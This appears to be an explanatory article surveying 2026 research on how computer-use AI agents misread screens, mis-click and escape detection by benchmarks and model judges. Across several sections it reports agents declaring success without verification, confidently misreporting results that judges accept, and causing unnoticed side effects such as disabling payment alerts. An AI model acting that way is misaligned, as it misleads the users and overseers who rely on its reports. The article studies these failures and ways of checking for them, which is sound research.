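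*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a spreadsheet program. An agent had to make a line chart and decided that the "Points and Lines" style was already selected, but the screen showed "Points Only" highlighted. It continued through the remaining settings and produced a chart with no lines, which would have happened even if every later click had worked correctly.

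Agents also often fail to notice that a click had no effect. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 122 genuine failures and attributed 36 of them to repeating an action that did nothing. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. The paper suggests, but does not test, using simple software to flag a repeated action followed by an identical screen, and warns that slow-loading pages could cause false alarms. This check would not catch a misread amount, because that error doesn't leave the agent repeating an action on an unchanged screen.

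A separate model that reviews the run can also miss the misreading. Sun and colleagues asked 27 models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. On a set of 284 difficult runs, the judges caught perception failures less often than planning failures, which tend to show in the agent's written reasoning. The judges also relied heavily on that writing. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge did. If the agent confidently reports paying $840 for invoice 1047, such a judge may accept the claim. Hiding the agent's account lowered the judges' accuracy by 7.2 points on average, so it isn't a remedy.

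### Small error rates over many steps

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and the errors are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99^50, or about 61%. To raise that chance to 90%, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.2%. The 1% is only an illustration, and measured rates of rewriting altered or misspelled words range from near zero to over half, depending on the model and the test.

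Real errors are rarely independent, and an agent may correct some of them. The table shows how different assumptions change the result when the average error rate stays at 1% per step.

| Assumption | Chance of no uncorrected error in 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and the agent corrects none | 61% |
| All errors occur in one task out of ten, at 10% per step | 90% |
| A check finds and fixes half of the errors | 78% |
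| A check finds and fixes four fifths of the errors | 90% |
| The same check also spoils 0.5% of correct steps | 71% |

In the second row, nine out of ten tasks have no errors, but the tenth almost certainly has at least one. An app with tiny text or an unusual layout could cause this pattern. Errors within a single task can also share a cause. If "Flite" appears on five screens and the agent reads it as "Flight" each time, it has made one mistake, and its later readings seem to confirm the first.

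An error can also take the agent to an unfamiliar screen, where further errors are more likely. This makes recovery harder, though it doesn't change the agent's chance of a run with no errors.

Longer tasks leave more room for error. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must find the right amount in messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, compared with 83.5% on the much shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified.

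Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. If 83.5% of 30-step tasks succeed, the failure rate is about 0.6% per step, and at that rate about 15% of 318-step tasks would succeed. Task length alone could therefore produce a drop of this size, but it may not be the cause, because the long tasks also demand different skills. The 0.6% rate also covers every kind of mistake, not just misreadings.

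Agents seem to put little effort into recovering from their errors. In *OSWorld 2.0*, they used under 7% of their budget to find and repair them. To test what happens when an agent gets another chance, Weijia Zhang and colleagues took 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, returned the computer to just before the mistake that people had identified, and let the agent continue.

The agent completed 20 of the 144 tasks when it had only a record of its earlier actions, and 22 when it was asked to work out what had gone wrong. It completed 43 with a diagnosis from Gemini 2.5 Pro and notes on similar past failures, close to the 46 it completed with a diagnosis written by people.

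The gain may not come from the diagnosis alone, because the runs with a diagnosis also used extra software that read the text on the screen and predicted where the agent should click. The agent also learned from every prompt that the first attempt had fallen short. An agent paying a real invoice wouldn't know this, and it couldn't restore the bank account to its state before the payment.

### Grading a click by what it does

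A click that misses its target can still have the intended effect. An online shop may link both a product's picture and its title to the same page, and clicking the words beside a checkbox often ticks it. Click accuracy counts a click as correct only if it lands in the one labelled box. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead count a click as correct if it has the same effect as clicking the target.

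The software opens a page in a browser, hovers over a point, and records the page before and after clicking. It then classifies the effect as a new page, a new window, a request that could change data, a dialog, a visible change or nothing. It blocks page loads and data-changing requests so that clicks don't alter data on the server. It assigns the target the most common effect of clicks inside its box, ignoring clicks that do nothing.

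Yuan and colleagues ran three models on Gitea, a site for hosting code, and Oscar, an online shop.

| | Accuracy by box → by effect, Gitea (%) | Clicks outside the box with the right effect, Gitea (%) | Accuracy by box → by effect, Oscar (%) | Clicks outside the box with the right effect, Oscar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3 → 84.3 | 20.5 | 91.3 → 93.0 | 34.0 |
| GTA1-7B | 81.1 → 83.2 | 19.9 | 90.1 → 92.6 | 38.1 |
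| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7 → 81.9 | 17.6 | 90.3 → 92.3 | 29.7 |

On Gitea, UI-Venus made 130 more correct clicks, which should have raised its accuracy by 3.6 points. Its accuracy rose by only 2.0 points because some clicks inside the box had a different effect from the one recorded earlier. Clicking the exact centre of every box also failed to reproduce the recorded effect 1.9% of the time, so most of the difference probably comes from small changes in the pages rather than bad clicks.

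The instructions in this test quoted the target's text, so identical copies matched equally well. When another model rewrote the instructions as everyday requests, such as "Go to the admin configuration page", 14.3% of rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar had the right effect.

ScreenSpot-v2 contains only screenshots, so Yuan and colleagues judged a sample of 360 rejected clicks from 11 models by eye. On web pages, 14.4% of the clicks they could judge would have had the right effect, compared with about 1% on phone and desktop screens, where controls usually have only one clickable area.

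The share of rejected clicks that were actually right was higher for stronger models, at 20.6% for clicks from the three models in the table and 2.9% for those made only by 3-billion-parameter models. Stronger models' rejected clicks more often land on a second copy of the target, its label, or part of the button outside the box. Still, about four fifths of their rejected clicks were wrong. On Gitea, 301 test items had several elements that matched the instruction but did different things, and these items stayed difficult under either scoring method. An invoice list with a "Pay" button in every row presents the same problem.

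Comparing effects can also hide a dangerous mistake. When Yuan and colleagues checked 30 targets where the two scoring methods disagreed, 28 were real disagreements. In one of the other two, the "Delete" links for three different items all opened the same confirmation dialog, so the software treated them as equivalent and would have marked an agent correct for clicking the wrong one. The method also assumes that the target needs a click, so it wouldn't detect that payment alerts were already on.

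### What benchmark scores miss

Box scoring understates how often models click correctly. Yuan and colleagues estimate that it lowers ScreenSpot-v2 scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. Across 58 published comparisons, the median gap between a new model and the strongest earlier one of its size was only 1.15 points. The scoring rule can therefore change a score by as much as a typical reported improvement.

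Full-task scores can be too low as well. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 23 (15.3%) were wrongly judged. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded but the scoring software rejected its answer, and in seven the task was broken. They didn't review recorded successes, so their study doesn't measure how often benchmarks pass an agent that failed.

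Wrongly accepting failed runs is a particular risk when another model does the scoring. The most accurate judge in *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 11% of failed runs overall and 30% of those in the difficult set. Software that checks only the final result can miss other changes the agent made. If it confirms that the firm has paid invoice 1047 but doesn't check the alerts switch, a run that also turned off the alerts gets full marks.

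Model judges are also poor at detecting side effects in successful runs. The best judge, GPT-5.5, scored 58.7% on the measure Sun and colleagues used, and a judge that always reported no side effects would score 50%.

### How many failed tasks begin with a misreading

*CUADebug* has the most detailed count. People traced 204 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, to the earliest mistake that caused each failure. Problems with planning and keeping track of the task caused 110 failures, while 61 began with errors in perceiving the screen or operating its controls.

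| Earliest mistake | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Clicking the wrong element or coordinates | 21 |
| Seeing content correctly but misunderstanding its meaning | 14 |
| Overlooking something visible | 11 |
| Misreading or misidentifying visible content | 8 |
| Using the wrong gesture or input method | 4 |
| Seeing something that wasn't there | 2 |
| Connecting information from the wrong parts of the screen | 1 |

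Nearby-text substitutions, valid-word errors and attribute misclassifications would mostly fall under three categories: wrong elements, misread content and wrongly connected information. Those categories account for 30 runs, or 15%. This is a rough estimate because some of the 21 wrong clicks may just have been badly aimed. The annotators could also see a model's proposed diagnosis, which may have influenced their choices.

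Other studies give very different shares. Dong and colleagues attributed only nine of their 122 genuine failures to clicking the wrong control or coordinates, but they had no separate category for misread text. In *ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on requests from older adults, visual or action errors caused two of 63 failures. More than half came from misunderstanding the request or trying something the agent couldn't do, as expected in a test full of vague and indirect requests.

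*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes 37% of failures to gaps in knowledge and planning and 30.4% to declaring success without checking. Subtracting all the other published figures leaves 23.4% for finding the wrong element and repeating the same action combined, so finding the wrong element accounts for at most 23.4% of failures.

Perception matters more in some tasks. In Xu and colleagues' late-2025 tests of browser agents, most systems scored lower on visual skills than on operating controls. GPT-5 scored 23% on visual skills and 29% on operating controls. Agents scored zero at reading exact values from charts and tables, which an invoice task could require. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), 90.2% of failures in the ordinary computer-use setting came from not matching the user's description or visual reference to the right item on a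 website. This category includes more than misread labels, because the agent also has to work out which item the user means.

None of these studies counts the three errors separately. They also examine only failed runs, so they miss misreadings that did damage without failing the task, such as switching off the alerts. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents fail mostly because they lose track of requirements, guess instead of asking, or skip verification, and that basic control of the interface isn't the main problem. But an agent that skips verification will also miss its own misreadings, so those errors aren't safe just because perception accounts for a small share of failures.

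### Getting the text without reading pixels

An agent may be able to avoid reading pixels altogether. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) describes software that turns the Windows accessibility tree, or the equivalent information from a web page, into a short list of elements for a language model, each with an identifier such as "A2". The model chooses an identifier and an action, and the software carries out the action. The software can also query Windows for the element under the pointer, which could confirm the target of a planned click.

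For the invoice, this could supply the exact spelling of "Flite", the state of the alerts switch and the position of the right button. But Thota only proposes an evaluation and reports no comparison with screenshot agents. The demonstrations cover simple tasks, such as writing text in Notepad. Thota also lists incomplete trees, ambiguous names, duplicate controls and custom-drawn interfaces as limits. If every row's button is named "Pay" and nothing links it to an invoice, the model can still choose the wrong one. It might also change "Flite" to "Flight" when it writes the name, since language models sometimes rewrite unusual strings even when they receive them as text.

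A second reading by conventional OCR would catch some of these changes. Suppose the model misreads 1% of names and the OCR program 2%, independently. Both would be wrong on only 0.02% of names, but they would disagree on about 3%, and someone would have to resolve those disagreements. The check would help less if both misread the same blurred letters. OCR also takes no instructions, so it would confirm an "$840" that the agent had read from the wrong row.

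A second vision-language model may add less, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *OSReward*, a majority vote among the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. In 99% of cases, at least one judge in the full group was right, but voting couldn't identify which one. *ConClick* also found that several models often click the same distractor. Agreement between similar models is therefore weak evidence that a reading is right.

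If the agent copied "Flite" from the invoice and pasted it into the search box, the model wouldn't have to spell it. The agent would still have to select the right text, which it can't do if the invoice is a scan or the label isn't selectable in the app. LUMOS pastes long passages that the model has written, because typing them character by character caused errors. This wouldn't correct a name the model had already misread.

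### Checking the result and asking the user

LUMOS inspects the interface again after every action to check whether the action worked. This should help most with switches, because a click changes their appearance. If the alerts switch is now off and the user wants it on, the agent can click it again. But the check depends on reading the switch correctly, which the untrained OS-Atlas agent failed to do in the Wi-Fi task.

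A second look is less likely to correct a misread name. In *CUADebug*, Claude's attempts to diagnose its own failures helped little, even after it knew that something had gone wrong. It might be better to ask a separate reader for the amount on invoice 1047 without revealing the agent's answer, then compare the two answers. None of the studies described here tests this.

Any checker needs to see the original screen. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their two model judges changed 12 of 150 verdicts and the other changed 13, and both found fewer wrongly rejected runs. For the invoice, the checker needs the screenshot showing the original row, because the final confirmation page would only repeat the $840.

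For steps that are hard to undo, the remaining option is to ask the user. LUMOS requires confirmation before it sends an email or deletes data, but Thota doesn't report how often this prevents mistakes. *Plover* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that users can help. Its 26 breakdowns included seven perception errors and five misread states, and it describes both kinds as recoverable through small corrections from the user, such as an explanation or a mark on the screen. However, these corrections came during a task and did not involve approving a final payment.

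A request to approve "$840 to Flight Supplies" helps only if the user remembers the right amount or company. Showing the invoice row beside the payment details would let the user compare them. Users who get too many requests may start approving them without looking, so it makes sense to ask only before steps with serious consequences.

The agent shouldn't be the only judge of which steps need approval. If it mistakes a "Pay" button for a tab, it may click it without asking. A rule in the banking software that holds every payment for approval would work even if the agent misidentified the button. That rule wouldn't stop the agent from switching off payment alerts, unless the developer had protected that setting too.
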